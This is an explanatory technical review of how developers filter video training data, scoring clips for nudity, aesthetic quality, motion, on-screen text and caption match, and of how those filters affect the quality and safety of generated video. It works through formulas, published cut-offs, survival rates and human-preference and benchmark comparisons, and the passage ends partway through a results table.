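# Filtering video training data for nudity, aesthetics, motion and caption match: effects on the quality and safety of generated video

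## What do video generators learn from, and where does filtering come in?

A video generator is a program that produces a short video from a written description, a still picture, or both. It learns how water moves and what a face looks like from a very large number of short, captioned videos, rather than from rules written by its developers. Much of that material comes from the web, and a good deal of it is unsuitable: slideshows, shaky phone footage, screens full of text, pornography. Developers therefore filter it by scoring every example automatically and dropping those on the wrong side of a cutoff. Filtering is meant to make the output look better and to make the generator less able to produce nudity, sexual content or gore. Developers usually filter for both purposes in the same pipeline. *S2DiT* (2026), which describes a video generator for phones, reports that safety and quality filters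 together left 300 million images and 50 million videos.

Researchers have tested filtering's effect on quality mostly in video models. The controlled experiments on safety use image models, which learn by the same method but from still pictures, so their results may not hold for video.

### From noise to video

Diffusion models now dominate image and video generation, as *AttentionBender* (2026) notes. To train one, developers take a clip from the training pool (the captioned clips or images left after selection), add random noise to it, and have a neural network estimate the clean clip from the noisy one and the caption. Sometimes the noise is light, and sometimes it is so heavy that nothing of the clip remains visible. Blattmann, Dockhorn and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Video Diffusion*, wrote the quantity that training drives down as

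$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_\sigma \,\lVert D_\theta(x_0+n;\sigma,c)-x_0\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean clip, $n$ is noise of strength $\sigma$, $c$ is the caption, $D_\theta$ is the network's estimate and $\lambda_\sigma$ is a weight for each noise level. The formula averages the squared distance between the estimate and the clean clip over the pool. Some newer models use a related method, flow matching. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2026) describes a network that receives a blend of clip and noise and learns to predict the difference between them. With either method, the network usually works on a compressed version of the video, because raw pixels would take too much computing.

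To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, with the user's prompt in place of the caption, removing a little noise each time.

The formula does not measure beauty, realism or decency. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the clean clips that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how common such clips are in the pool and how well they fit. Under heavy noise, almost any clip with a suitable caption could have produced it, so the common ones count most in the average. Repeating this over many steps produces videos with roughly the pool's mix of features. If a third of the clips captioned "a woman reads" barely move, about a third of the videos generated from that caption should barely move either. The match is rough partly because developers usually add "guidance", which pushes every step harder towards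 the prompt and so away from the pool's frequencies.

Blattmann and colleagues saw this during development. Models trained on early versions of their filtered pool tended to generate videos full of writing, so the team removed every clip in which text covered more than 7% of the frame. This observation did not come from a controlled comparison, but it fits the mathematics. It also indicates that a filter changes how often things occur in the pool without putting a rule into the model.

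### The path of one raw video

Developers first use software to find the cuts in a downloaded video, the points where one shot ends and another begins, because a model trained on clips with cuts in them will generate cuts. Slow fades are harder to detect than hard cuts, so Blattmann and colleagues ran their detector at three frame rates to catch both. This gave them about four times as many clips as the videos' metadata had. The procedure has changed little since. *Hy-Nomas* (2026), which describes a system for generating interactive worlds, follows the same order: divide each video into five-minute segments, split these at shot boundaries, then filter by length, resolution, motion, clarity and aesthetic score.

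Each training example is a short piece of video called a clip. Tencent's *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) gives a clip length of 2 to 10 seconds. A clip normally holds a single shot, but *Visko Orbis 1.0* (2026), which describes a generator of long interactive videos, keeps neighbouring shots together when they form one event and allows clips of up to 240 seconds.

The clips then need captions, and nobody can write hundreds of millions of them by hand. Blattmann and colleagues used one model to describe the middle frame, a second to describe the video, and a language model to merge the two descriptions. Motif Technologies' *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) uses a single pass of one vision-language model (a model that takes in pictures and text together) to produce both the captions and a set of tags, including "nsfw", "watermark" and "quality". These tags help determine whether a clip stays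 in the training data. If the model misreads a clip, both the caption and a tag can be wrong.

Further programs score the clip for qualities such as appeal, motion and sharpness, and filters use the scores to keep or drop it. Filtering reduced Blattmann and colleagues' dataset from 577 million clips to 152 million. *Wan* (2025) reports that the first checks, which need little computation, removed about half of Alibaba's material on their own. Such figures come from developers who choose to publish them, and *Summer-22B* (2026) points out that many details of industrial pipelines remain proprietary.

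### How a score becomes a decision

Several of these scores rest on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a picture or a text in such a way that similar inputs get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. The *Motif-Video 2B* pipeline uses it to find copies: it reduces one frame of each video to 512 numbers and treats two videos as duplicates if their similarity exceeds 0.9.

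CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, maps images and texts to embeddings in the same space, so the cosine similarity between a frame's embedding and a caption's indicates how well they match. It processes one picture at a time, so it doesn't capture movement. Blattmann and colleagues computed the caption similarity for the first, middle and last frame of each clip, and derived an aesthetic score from the same embeddings.

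Other scores come from classifiers, models that measure how strongly an input resembles some category, often on a scale from 0 to 1. A score is a probability only if, for example, 69% of the clips scored 0.69 for "watermark" really have a watermark, and developers seldom check that. A clip is kept or removed depending on which side of a cut-off its score falls. Moving the cut-off to catch more bad clips also removes more good ones.

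Hugging Face's *Build awesome datasets for video generation* (2025) describes filtering videos of objects crushed by a press. The company, which hosts open models and datasets, kept only videos with a watermark score below 0.1 and an aesthetic score above 5.5, which left 47 of 1,493. Every sampled frame had to pass, so a clip could be rejected for showing the crushing that the dataset was meant to capture. A toy castle, for example, scored 5.50 for aesthetics while whole and 4.44 as it collapsed. Hugging Face concluded that an aesthetic minimum of about 4.25 to 4.5 would have worked better, and that scoring the first frame would have been enough. The method of combining frame scores to accept or reject a clip can matter as much as the cut-off.

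Filters that each remove few clips can also remove most of them when combined. In the pipeline of *AlayaWorld* (2026), another interactive-world system, a clip must pass every test, including a length of at least 3 seconds, a resolution of at least 720p, and on-screen graphics covering no more than 4% of the picture. If ten independent filters each let through 90% of clips, only about 35% would pass them all. Some developers limit this loss by using relative cut-offs, such as dropping the quarter of clips with the lowest aesthetic scores. Team Visko sets different cut-offs for different material, because animation, sport and low-light footage normally score differently.

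### Stages of training

A generator does not learn from one pool. Blattmann and colleagues set out a three-stage recipe that others have widely followed: pretraining on images, pretraining on a large number of low-resolution clips, then fine-tuning on a small set of high-quality ones. The current version has more steps. These are the amounts in the *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report*:

| Stage | Resolution | Examples |
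|---|---|---|
| Image pretraining | 256p, then 512p | 5 billion images, then 1 billion |
| Video pretraining, first step | 256p | 800 million clips |
| Video pretraining, second step | 480p | 200 million clips |
| Video pretraining, last steps | 720p | 100 million clips |
| Continued training | 480p and 720p | 1 million clips for each task |

The team then fine-tunes the model on videos selected strictly for appeal, clarity and smooth motion, and afterwards trains it on human preferences between generated videos. Preference training also improves quality, so it is hard to attribute a finished model's visual quality to filtering.

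Quality cut-offs rise from one training stage to the next. Tencent's earlier *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes four pools built with increasingly strict thresholds and a fifth picked by hand. Safety filters tend to apply from the start. Team Visko requires every clip to pass the safety filter before it enters any pool, but applies the quality filter only after the broad first phase of pretraining. Motif Technologies likewise removes clips tagged "nsfw" at the outset, but excludes clips tagged as low quality only from 480p upwards.

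Many teams start from an existing image generator instead of doing the first stage, image pretraining, themselves. Blattmann and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and *Open-Sora 2.0* started from Flux. The resulting video model inherits whatever the image generator learned from images that the video team never filtered.

Not all developers want to filter their training data more strictly. According to 杨 (2026), in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*, a launch report in the Chinese trade press, MAGI-2's developers kept as much as they could of the frequent cuts, on-screen text and complex motion found in real footage. They hoped the video generator would learn to handle such scenes during pretraining, leaving less to fix in later stages.

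### Filtering data, prompts and outputs

Developers can also filter outside training. A prompt filter checks the user's request before the generator runs, and an output filter checks the finished video before the user gets it. OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card describes both, with classifiers that check the prompt, then the frames and audio transcript of the result. (OpenAI withdrew Sora on April 26, 2026, according to a notice on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025).) OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes a similar arrangement for the company's image generator, in which a classifier refuses some requests outright and a second model checks both the inputs and the picture.

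These checks hold because the company runs the model on its own servers and keeps the weights, the numbers that training produced, to itself. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The smallest version of *Wan* needs 8.19 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have. A developer can ship a prompt or output filter with the code, but whoever runs the code can delete the filter. Of the three safeguards, only the choice of training data is built into the weights, and a user can still undo it by fine-tuning the model on whatever the developer left out. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a large trade in such adapted models to a small number of open-weight model families.

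Open-weight models are now a reasonable substitute for closed ones. At least one was among the top three video generators in blind human comparisons in November 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

### When the user supplies the first frame

Text-to-video generation starts from a prompt alone, while image-to-video generation also uses a picture from the user, normally as the first frame. The same model often does both. Motif Technologies trains its model on the image-to-video task in 30% of batches once that training begins, using the clip's own first frame as the picture. The *Motif-Video 2B* report warns that a model which always receives a clean first frame can learn to copy it at the expense of motion, so the team blurs the frame during the noisiest part of training.

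This difference matters considerably for safety. A text-to-video model has to generate everything visible from what it learned, whereas the user of an image-to-video model supplies the person, the setting and the state of dress, and the model mainly adds movement. Removing nude clips from the training data should therefore restrict image-to-video generation less than text-to-video generation, although the model still has to generate whatever the first frame does not show.

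### What "NSFW" covers

NSFW ("not safe for work") mainly means nudity and sexual content, but developers set its boundaries differently. Team Visko screens for sexual content, and separately for sexual exploitation of minors, graphic violence, self-harm, extremist material and several other categories, with allowances for medical, educational or documentary footage. Alibaba's team mentions only an "NSFW score" from an internal model. *T2VSafetyBench* (2024), a safety test for text-to-video models, uses "NSFW rate" for pornography, violence, public figures, discrimination and misinformation. The Open-Sora model of that time had an NSFW rate of nearly 100% for violence, which doesn't measure how often it generates nudity.

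Two measures depend on where that line is drawn. The contamination rate is the share of a training pool that a given classifier labels unsafe. The unsafe output rate is the share of images or videos, generated from a given set of prompts, that a given classifier labels unsafe. Changing the classifier can change either rate, even if the pool and the model stay the same.

Legal categories are different again. Many countries allow sexual images of consenting adults, ban sexual images of children, and increasingly ban sexual images of real people made without their consent. These distinctions depend on the age and consent of the person shown, but a classifier works only from pixels.

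## How are aesthetic quality, motion and caption match scored, and where are the cut-offs set?

Developers mostly compute the three main quality scores (aesthetic quality, motion and caption match) with ready-made tools and choose the cut-offs themselves. The aesthetic and caption-match scores rely on models trained on still images, so the software picks frames from a clip, scores each one and combines the results. Only the motion score depends on comparing frames with each other.

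### Aesthetic score

The most common predictor of aesthetic quality uses CLIP to turn a frame into an embedding, and a small neural network to turn the embedding into a score. The network is trained to match people's ratings of how appealing images look. Salesforce used this predictor for a text-to-video model, with a cut-off of 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024, *xGen-VideoSyn-1*).

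A clip's score is usually the mean over its sampled frames:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(v(f_i)\big)$$

Here $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are the frames, $v(f_i)$ is the CLIP embedding of a frame and $g$ is the small network.

Developers differ in which frames they score. The *Open-Sora 2.0* team scores the first, middle and last frames. *Open-Sora Plan* (2024), which describes a separate open-source project, uses five evenly spaced frames. According to *Filtering*, the documentation for an NVIDIA data-preparation program, the software can sample one frame a second and keep either the mean score or, by default, the lowest.

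The mean and the minimum frame score can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose three frames of a clip score 5.0, 5.0 and 3.2 because the last one is dark. With a cut-off of 3.5, the example in NVIDIA's documentation, the clip passes on its mean of 4.4 but fails on its minimum of 3.2. The minimum is also stricter on longer clips. If each sampled frame had an independent 5% chance of falling below the cut-off, a 5-second clip scored once a second would fail 23% of the time and a 10-second clip 40%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real gap is smaller, but the minimum still favours short clips.

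Raising the aesthetic cut-off slightly can remove many clips, because most scores are close together in the middle of the scale. Most of the clips in the *Open-Sora 2.0* dataset score between 4.5 and 5.5. If they were evenly spread over that range, raising the cut-off from 4.5 to 4.75 would remove a quarter of them.

A cut-off also means little without the name of the predictor. *SymphoMotion* (2026), which describes a generator with separate controls for camera and object movement, reports keeping videos that score above 5 on the CLIP-based predictor from LAION, a group that publishes image datasets. *VidaForge* (2026), which describes an open toolkit for comparing ways of selecting video data, uses a newer predictor built on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Its scores run from 0 to 1 and clips need 0.1 to pass, so the two cut-offs alone don't show which filter is stricter.

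### Motion score

Optical flow is a map of how far, and in which direction, each point of the picture moves between two frames. The motion score is normally the average length of these movements, over all points and all pairs of neighbouring sampled frames:

$$M=\frac{1}{(n-1)\,|\Omega|}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\sum_{x\in\Omega}\lVert F_t(x)\rVert$$

$F_t(x)$ is the movement of point $x$ between sampled frame $t$ and the next one, $n$ is the number of sampled frames, and $|\Omega|$ is the number of points.

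Blattmann and colleagues computed optical flow in two ways. For the hundreds of millions of clips in pretraining, they used the Farnebäck algorithm, an older method that needs no neural network, at two frames per second. To save storage, they shrank each flow map until its shorter side was 16 pixels. They described the result as a rough approximation. Because the fine-tuning set was much smaller, they could use RAFT, a neural network that estimates flow more accurately, at a resolution of 800 by 450.

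The average doesn't distinguish a small object moving quickly from a slight shift of the whole picture. A ball that covers 5% of the picture and travels 20 pixels against a still background scores 1, and so does a camera pan that shifts the whole picture by 1 pixel. *ContentV* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance's developers tried to separate the two cases for an 8-billion-parameter text-to-video model. They fit to the flow map the change of perspective that a moving camera would cause, treat this as the background's movement, and use it to correct the foreground's flow. The clip's score is the average of a foreground score and a background score. If each of these covers only its own part of the picture, the ball scores 10 and the pan 0.5.

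Flow lengths also depend on the time between frames and on the resolution. A car that crosses the picture at constant speed moves 12 times as far between frames taken at 2 per second as between frames taken at 24 per second. At double the resolution, the same movement covers twice as many pixels. *AlayaWorld* therefore computes flow per second, which removes the effect of the time between frames. Dividing the flow by the picture's width or diagonal would remove the effect of resolution.

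Several cheaper measures avoid optical flow networks altogether:

- **Codec motion vectors.** Compressed video files already store part of each frame as instructions for shifting blocks of another frame. NVIDIA's software reads these instructions, in its example for only half of each clip's duration, and drops clips whose average falls below 0.00098. A second, much lower limit applies to the stillest patch of the picture.
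- **VMAF motion.** VMAF is Netflix's measure of video quality. One of its components is the average change in brightness, pixel by pixel, from one frame to the next. *Open-Sora 2.0*, *SymphoMotion* and *VidaForge* all use it, the last with a penalty for frequent scene cuts.
- **Frame differences.** Qin and colleagues convert frames to greyscale, subtract each from the next and mark the pixels that changed by more than a set amount. Blurring and clean-up steps remove specks caused by slight camera shake or shadows. The score is the share of marked pixels, so it measures how much of the picture changed, and a fast object may score no higher than a slow one.
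- **LPIPS.** This is a distance between two pictures that a neural network computes, designed to match human judgements of similarity. The *Open-Sora Plan* team uses its mean over a clip as the motion score.

*Open-Sora Plan* also reuses the LPIPS distances between neighbouring frames to detect cuts. The program marks a cut where a distance is more than 2 standard deviations above the clip's mean and larger than 0.35, or more than 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and larger than 0.2. If a clip has 99 distances of 0.05 and one of 0.40, the large one is about 10 standard deviations above the mean, so the program splits the clip there. If every distance in a car chase is 0.25, none is above the mean, so the shot stays whole. The team checked the method by hand on 2,000 videos and found it accurate enough for its purposes, but gave no error rate.

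### Why motion has an upper limit

The lower limit on motion scores removes slideshows and near-static shots. Blattmann and colleagues used only this limit, but many later teams also drop clips that score very high, as described in *Open-Sora 2.0* and in *Kairos* (2026), a paper on a system for robots and other physical machines.

Very high motion scores often have causes other than movement, such as a cut that the detector missed. The flow program then compares two unrelated pictures and reports large, meaningless displacements. A calm 5-second clip sampled twice a second has ten frames and nine gaps between them. If eight gaps show 2 pixels of movement and the ninth contains a cut that registers as 100, the mean is 12.9. An upper limit of 8 would remove this clip, but a limit of 20 would not.

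Shaky cameras also raise the motion score. *Open-Sora 2.0* uses a separate test for them, which flags a clip if its average frame-to-frame change is too large. Subtitles can raise the score as well, because text that appears and disappears changes many pixels even when nothing in the scene moves. *Open-Sora Plan* found that subtitles had distorted its scores because it had measured motion before cropping them out. It measured motion again after cropping and removed another 2% of the original clips.

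An upper limit on motion also removes some real sport, dance and action, so developers have looked for ways to control motion without dropping such clips. For *Goku*, a family of generators from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025) set upper and lower limits and also wrote the motion score into the caption of every clip they kept. The model can then learn how much movement each score represents, and a user can request more or less movement by putting a score in the prompt. Ge and colleagues found that adding the score improved control over motion. The *Open-Sora 2.0* team also adds the score to its captions.

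### Caption match

The frame-text similarity is the mean cosine similarity between the embeddings of the sampled frames and the embedding of the caption:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(v(f_i),\,t(c)\big)$$

Here $t(c)$ is CLIP's embedding of the caption $c$. A picture and a caption that fit each other well often score only about 0.3 with CLIP. If the caption is "a dog runs along a beach" and the dog has left the picture by the last of three sampled frames, the frames might score 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10. The mean of 0.23 could put the clip among the poorly matched ones, even though the caption describes most of it correctly.

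The mean does not depend on the order of the frames. If every frame embedding is scaled to length 1, $S$ depends only on the average of those embeddings. A clip of a man sitting down therefore gets the same score for "a man sits down" when it is played backwards.

Blattmann and colleagues computed the similarity between each clip and its three machine-written captions to find outliers, where a captioning model had described something that was not in the clip.

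Published cut-offs for caption match are rare. The filtering steps in *Open-Sora Plan*, Ge and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues include none. These teams generated new captions for their clips, so they have less need to filter out bad ones, provided that the captioning model is reliable. Lin and colleagues found that larger captioning models were more accurate and invented less, but the 72-billion-parameter version needed too much computing time to describe tens of millions of clips. They used a 7-billion-parameter version for pretraining and the larger one for the selected clips used afterwards. For those selected clips, they also replaced the image-based aesthetic predictor with a model built on VideoCLIP, a version of CLIP for video. This model scores visual quality and agreement with the text together, so the separate effect of caption match on the selection is no longer visible.

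### Text overlays and blur

Text filters run a text detector on some frames and measure the area of the boxes it draws around writing. Blattmann and colleagues limited the total area of all the boxes to 7% of the frame. Ge and colleagues limited only the largest box, to 2% of the frame, or 1% at higher resolutions. A frame with ten captions of 0.9% each would pass the second test at any resolution but fail the first. Qin and colleagues set the limit at 20,000 pixels, which is 2.2% of a 1280 by 720 frame but 1% of a 1920 by 1080 frame.

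The *Open-Sora Plan* team cropped out subtitles near the edges of the frame instead of discarding the videos. They removed up to 20% from each side, which could leave as little as 36% of the picture. They kept text in the middle because they considered it reasonable in advertisements, lectures or libraries.

The standard blur test uses the Laplacian, which compares the brightness $I$ of each pixel with that of its four neighbours:

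$$L(x,y)=I(x{+}1,y)+I(x{-}1,y)+I(x,y{+}1)+I(x,y{-}1)-4I(x,y)$$

Sharp edges produce large positive and negative values of $L$, so a sharp picture has a high variance and a blurred one a low variance. *Open-Sora 2.0* tests five frames and uses the majority result. *Open-Sora Plan* tests technical quality separately because its aesthetic predictor shrinks each frame to 224 pixels, a size at which a heavily compressed video can look fine. It adds DOVER, a model that rates technical quality separately from appeal, and drops clips that score below 0.

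### Published cut-offs

| Pipeline | Aesthetic score | Motion score | Text overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (example settings) | at least 3.5, lowest frame | at least 0.00098, codec vectors | not covered |
| Qin and colleagues | at least 4.5 | lower limit only, frame differences | box under 20,000 pixels |
| *Open-Sora Plan* | at least 4.75, mean of five frames | 0.001 to 0.3, LPIPS | cropped at the edges |
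| Ge and colleagues, 480p | at least 4.3 | 0.3 to 20, RAFT | largest box up to 2% |
| Ge and colleagues, 720p | at least 4.5 | 0.5 to 15, RAFT | largest box up to 1% |
| Ge and colleagues, 1080p | at least 4.5 | 0.5 to 8, RAFT | largest box up to 1% |
| *SymphoMotion* | above 5 | lower limit only, VMAF | no visibly excessive text |
| Lin and colleagues, strict subset | top 10% | top 10%, foreground weighted more | as in the first selection |
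| *VidaForge* | at least 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 | at least 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, VMAF | at least 0.5, where 1 is best |

The aesthetic cut-offs between 3.5 and 5 can be roughly compared because they all apply to CLIP-based predictors. A cut-off of 3.5 mainly removes clips that look bad, while 5 also removes a large part of ordinary footage. A developer training a model for robots doesn't much need beautiful footage and may well prefer the lower value. The motion figures can't be compared across rows because each method has its own unit.

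Ge and colleagues don't state the resolution at which they ran RAFT, so even their three rows may not be directly comparable. If they ran it at the video's resolution, the upper limit tightened by more than the drop from 20 to 8 pixels suggests, because 20 pixels is 2.3% of the width of a 480p frame and 8 pixels is 0.4% of the width of a 1080p frame.

Few teams explain how they chose their cut-offs. The *Open-Sora Plan* report justifies 4.75 by saying that it removes clips full of text and keeps good-looking ones. Blattmann and colleagues chose theirs more systematically. From a random sample of 9.8 million clips, they removed the lowest-scoring 12.5%, 25% or 50% by one score at a time, trained a model on each remainder and asked people which model's videos they preferred. They varied one score at a time because testing every combination of the four scores, including no filter, would have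 required 256 pools instead of 12. This method can't detect whether a cut-off that works well alone is too strict when combined with the others. Applying all the chosen cut-offs left 2.3 million clips, or 23% of the sample.

### How many clips survive

The *Open-Sora Plan* report gives the share of clips left after each step. The last column here, calculated from those figures, shows what share of the clips reaching each step was removed by it.

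| Step | Test | Clips left | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice into 16-second pieces | none | 100% | none |
| Split at cuts | 32 to 512 frames long | 97% | 3% |
| Measure motion | LPIPS mean of 0.001 to 0.3 | 89% | 8% |
| Crop subtitles | none | 89% | none |
| Score aesthetics | at least 4.75 | 49% | 45% |
| Score technical quality | DOVER score of at least 0 | 44% | 10% |
| Measure motion again | LPIPS mean of 0.001 to 0.3 | 42% | 5% |

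The aesthetic filter accounts for 40 of the 58 percentage points lost, partly because it runs before the DOVER test. According to the same report, the aesthetic predictor gives low scores to clips that are blurred, too dark, overexposed or marked with a prominent logo, and some of those would also have failed the DOVER test. If DOVER had come first, it would probably have removed more than 5 points and the aesthetic filter fewer than 40. *VidaForge* counts losses the same way, assigning each rejected clip to the first rule it fails. Losses counted this way depend on the order of the filters, so they are a poor guide to how much each filter matters.

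The order of the filters affects how much computation they need, but not which clips survive, as long as a clip must pass every test and no step alters it. NVIDIA's software measures motion first, using the codec's motion vectors, so that the slower aesthetic model has fewer clips to process. Ge and colleagues start with properties that a program can read from the file, such as length (at least 4 seconds) and bitrate (at least 500 kilobits per second). They note that a low bitrate usually means a static video or a plain background, so the bitrate check also removes some of the clips that a motion filter would reject.

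Overlap of this kind determines how much a set of filters removes in total. Take four filters that each drop a quarter of the clips. If the scores are independent, the share that passes all four is

$$0.75^4\approx 0.32$$

or about 32%. If the scores are perfectly correlated, the same quarter of the clips fails every test and 75% survive. Between these two lies the case where the scores follow bell curves and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. About 48% then survive, half as many again as under independence, with exactly the same cut-offs.

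Clips that score well on one measure can also tend to score badly on another. For example, clips with more motion could score lower on sharpness, since fast movement blurs frames. Two filters that each drop a quarter of the clips leave 56% if they are independent, but only 50% if no clip fails both. Four filters that each drop a different quarter would remove every clip.

Lin and colleagues kept the clips that were in the top 10% for both aesthetics and motion, which left one million out of "tens of millions". If the two scores were independent, 1% of clips would pass both cut-offs, so one million survivors would require a pool of 100 million. If the pool held 30 million clips, about 3% passed. The two scores therefore seem to be positively correlated, although this is a rough check because both clip counts are round and the aesthetic model also took account of the text.

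Survival rates from different pipelines can't be compared directly because the pipelines apply different rules. *VidaForge* reports that 352,000 of 716,000 clips passed, or 49%, but its rules also remove duplicates, favouring the near-copies with the highest sum of the four quality scores. The *SymphoMotion* team cut one million clips to about 35,000 because it also required visible movement of both the camera and objects, and used a vision-language model to find clips without moving objects. Five researchers then reviewed the remaining clips in 120 person-hours, or about 12 seconds per clip.

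### Tightening by stage, calibrating by source

Ge and colleagues published an early example, with full numbers, of cut-offs that tighten from one training stage to the next (see the table of cut-offs). Their pool shrinks from 36 million clips at 480p to 24 million at 720p and 7 million at 1080p. Part of this drop comes from the resolution requirement itself, because many web videos don't exist in 1080p. Ge and colleagues don't separate this effect from that of the tighter cut-offs.

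*Open-Sora 2.0* cut its training set from 70 million clips to 10 million while staying at the same low resolution, then to 5 million for the high-resolution stage. This was partly because training on a long clip was 40 times slower at the high resolution than at the low one, so the team taught the model movement with many low-resolution clips and kept high-resolution training for the best ones.

Later stages can also use different scorers. Besides the new aesthetic model, Lin and colleagues gave the foreground more weight in the motion score when selecting clips for the last stage. A clip of a camera gliding past a motionless building might therefore pass the motion filter for pretraining but fail it for the last stage, even if the percentile cut-off stayed the same. *Kairos* also filters out AI-generated videos, but only in some stages.

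Cut-offs can also vary by source, much as Team Visko varies them by type of material. A single motion limit for game footage, walking tours and indoor scans could remove most clips from some sources and very few from others. A relative cut-off computed over the whole collection has the same problem, because it still applies one threshold to every source. *AlayaWorld* sets each filter's cut-off separately for each source, after checking the filter's scores on about 200 clips from that source. Its test for smooth camera paths also uses separate reference values, because the camera moves so differently in walking videos and games.

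Two hundred clips is a small sample for setting a cut-off near the edge of a distribution. If a developer uses it to drop the lowest 5%, only ten clips fall below the cut-off, and the real loss could easily be anywhere between 2% and 8%. That is probably accurate enough to prevent gross errors, such as rejecting nearly all of a game's footage as too fast. Correcting the cut-off later takes little compute, because the software decodes each clip and runs RAFT only once, then stores the results. *VidaForge* likewise keeps the scores of rejected clips, so researchers can restore those clips under a different rule.

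*Avatar V* (2026), which describes a generator of talking and moving people, criticises chains of independent cut-offs as "brittle". Its software looks for the longest stretch of video that satisfies conditions on visual quality, motion and the share of time a face is visible, then cuts the clip to that stretch. If a 12-second shot goes out of focus for its last 2 seconds, a filter that requires every frame to pass would reject the whole shot, but this method can keep the first 10 seconds.

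## Do models trained on filtered clips make better videos?

In 2023, Blattmann and colleagues ran the first systematic test of filtering for video generators. People preferred videos from the model trained on filtered clips to those from an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered clips. Later tests, scored mostly by software, found much smaller effects, and in two of them the model trained on unfiltered clips did better.

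The results depend partly on what each test holds equal. Some tests compare pools of the same size, for example 50 million filtered clips with 50 million unfiltered ones, which shows whether filtered clips are better training data than random ones. Others compare an unfiltered pool with what is left of it after filtering and train both models for the same number of steps, so the model with the smaller pool trains on each clip more often. This second test matches the choice facing a developer with a fixed collection of clips and a fixed computing budget. Comparisons between whole datasets don't isolate the effect of filtering, because the sources, captions and cuts also differ.

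### From votes to rankings

To choose cut-offs, Blattmann and colleagues trained a set of models, each on their 9.8-million-clip sample with the worst clips on one score removed. Every model started from the same image generator and trained for 40,000 steps on batches of 256 clips, or about 10 million examples. The clips were only 8 frames long, at 256 by 256 pixels.

Each model generated a video for each of 64 prompts. For every prompt and every pair of models, the team collected about three votes on which video looked better and three on which followed the prompt better. It then converted the votes into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Every model starts at 1,000 points, and the ratings before each vote imply a probability that model 1 will win:

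$$E_1=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_2-R_1)/400}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. After the vote, the rating moves towards the result:

$$R_1'=R_1+K\,(S_1-E_1)$$

$S_1$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how much one vote can change a rating. Blattmann and colleagues used $K=1$, so a first win takes a model from 1,000 to 1,000.5. A win earns almost a full point against a much higher-rated model and almost nothing against a much lower-rated one. The order of the votes affects the ratings, so the team repeated the calculation 1,000 times with the votes shuffled.

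Ratings calculated this way show the order of the models more reliably than the distance between them. Each pair of models gets 192 votes, three on each of 64 prompts. If one model wins 60% of them, its lead should eventually settle at about 70 points, but each vote changes the ratings so little that the lead would reach only about 30 by the last vote. Two equally good models could also by chance split 192 independent votes 57% to 43%, and the real uncertainty is larger because several people judged the same two videos. A narrow win for one cut-off over its neighbour may therefore be luck.

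### The winning cut-offs

| Score | Share removed | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Caption match | lowest 50% | best-performing model |
| Text overlay | 25% with the most text | first for visual quality and on average |
| Aesthetic score | lowest 25% | visual quality counted for more than prompt-following |
| Motion score | lowest 25% | good on both criteria, but unfiltered clips ranked first overall |

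The model trained without a motion filter had the highest average rating because it followed prompts best. Blattmann and colleagues still added the filter to the pipeline, with the 25% cut-off, because they considered visual quality more important when judging a motion filter. That is a reasonable preference, but a developer who cares more about prompt following could use the same ratings to justify leaving the filter out.

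In the sample, 23% of clips passed all four of these cut-offs, close to the 21% that would pass if the four scores were independent. Filtering cut the full collection from 212 years of video to 51.

The procedure spread quickly. *Open-Sora* (2024), which describes an open-source video generator, reports filtering that mainly follows it. Some developers now filter far more strictly than Blattmann and colleagues tested. In *Allegro*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with 500 million clips and kept 48 million for low-resolution pretraining, 18 million for high-resolution pretraining and 2 million, or 0.4% of the original collection, for fine-tuning. Blattmann and colleagues' test kept 23% of clips, so it can't show whether filtering this strictly is still worthwhile.

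### Equal computing, fewer clips

Voters preferred the model trained on the 2.3 million filtered clips to the one trained on all 9.8 million, for both visual quality and prompt-following. Each model was trained on 10 million examples, which meant about 4.5 passes through the filtered clips but only about one through the full set. The benefit of better clips evidently outweighed the loss of variety.

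Blattmann and colleagues also found that a model trained on 50 million filtered clips beat the one trained on 2.3 million for the same number of steps. If both trained for 40,000 steps, as the study's appendix implies, the model with the larger pool trained on only about 10 million of its clips, each of them once. Its advantage would then come from training on more distinct clips instead of repeating the same 2.3 million.

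Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Koala-36M*, ran a similar test with software in place of voters. They used VBench, a benchmark that scores generated videos on 16 measures. Seven of these concern quality, including flicker, smoothness, amount of motion and aesthetic appeal. The other nine, grouped as "semantic", concern the match with the prompt, such as whether the right objects, colours and actions appear. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on making video generators faster, gives the formula for the total:

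$$\text{Total}=\frac{4\cdot\text{Quality}+\text{Semantic}}{5}$$

Wang and colleagues trained the same model from scratch on each pool, for 140 million examples of 2-second video:

| Training pool | Clips | Quality | Semantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 48 million | 77.58 | 46.68 | 71.40 |
| Filtered with hand-set cut-offs | 37 million | 77.04 | 45.48 | 70.73 |
| Filtered with a learned score | 36 million | 78.19 | 45.04 | 71.56 |
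| Unfiltered, with scores as input | 48 million | 78.23 | 58.74 | 74.33 |
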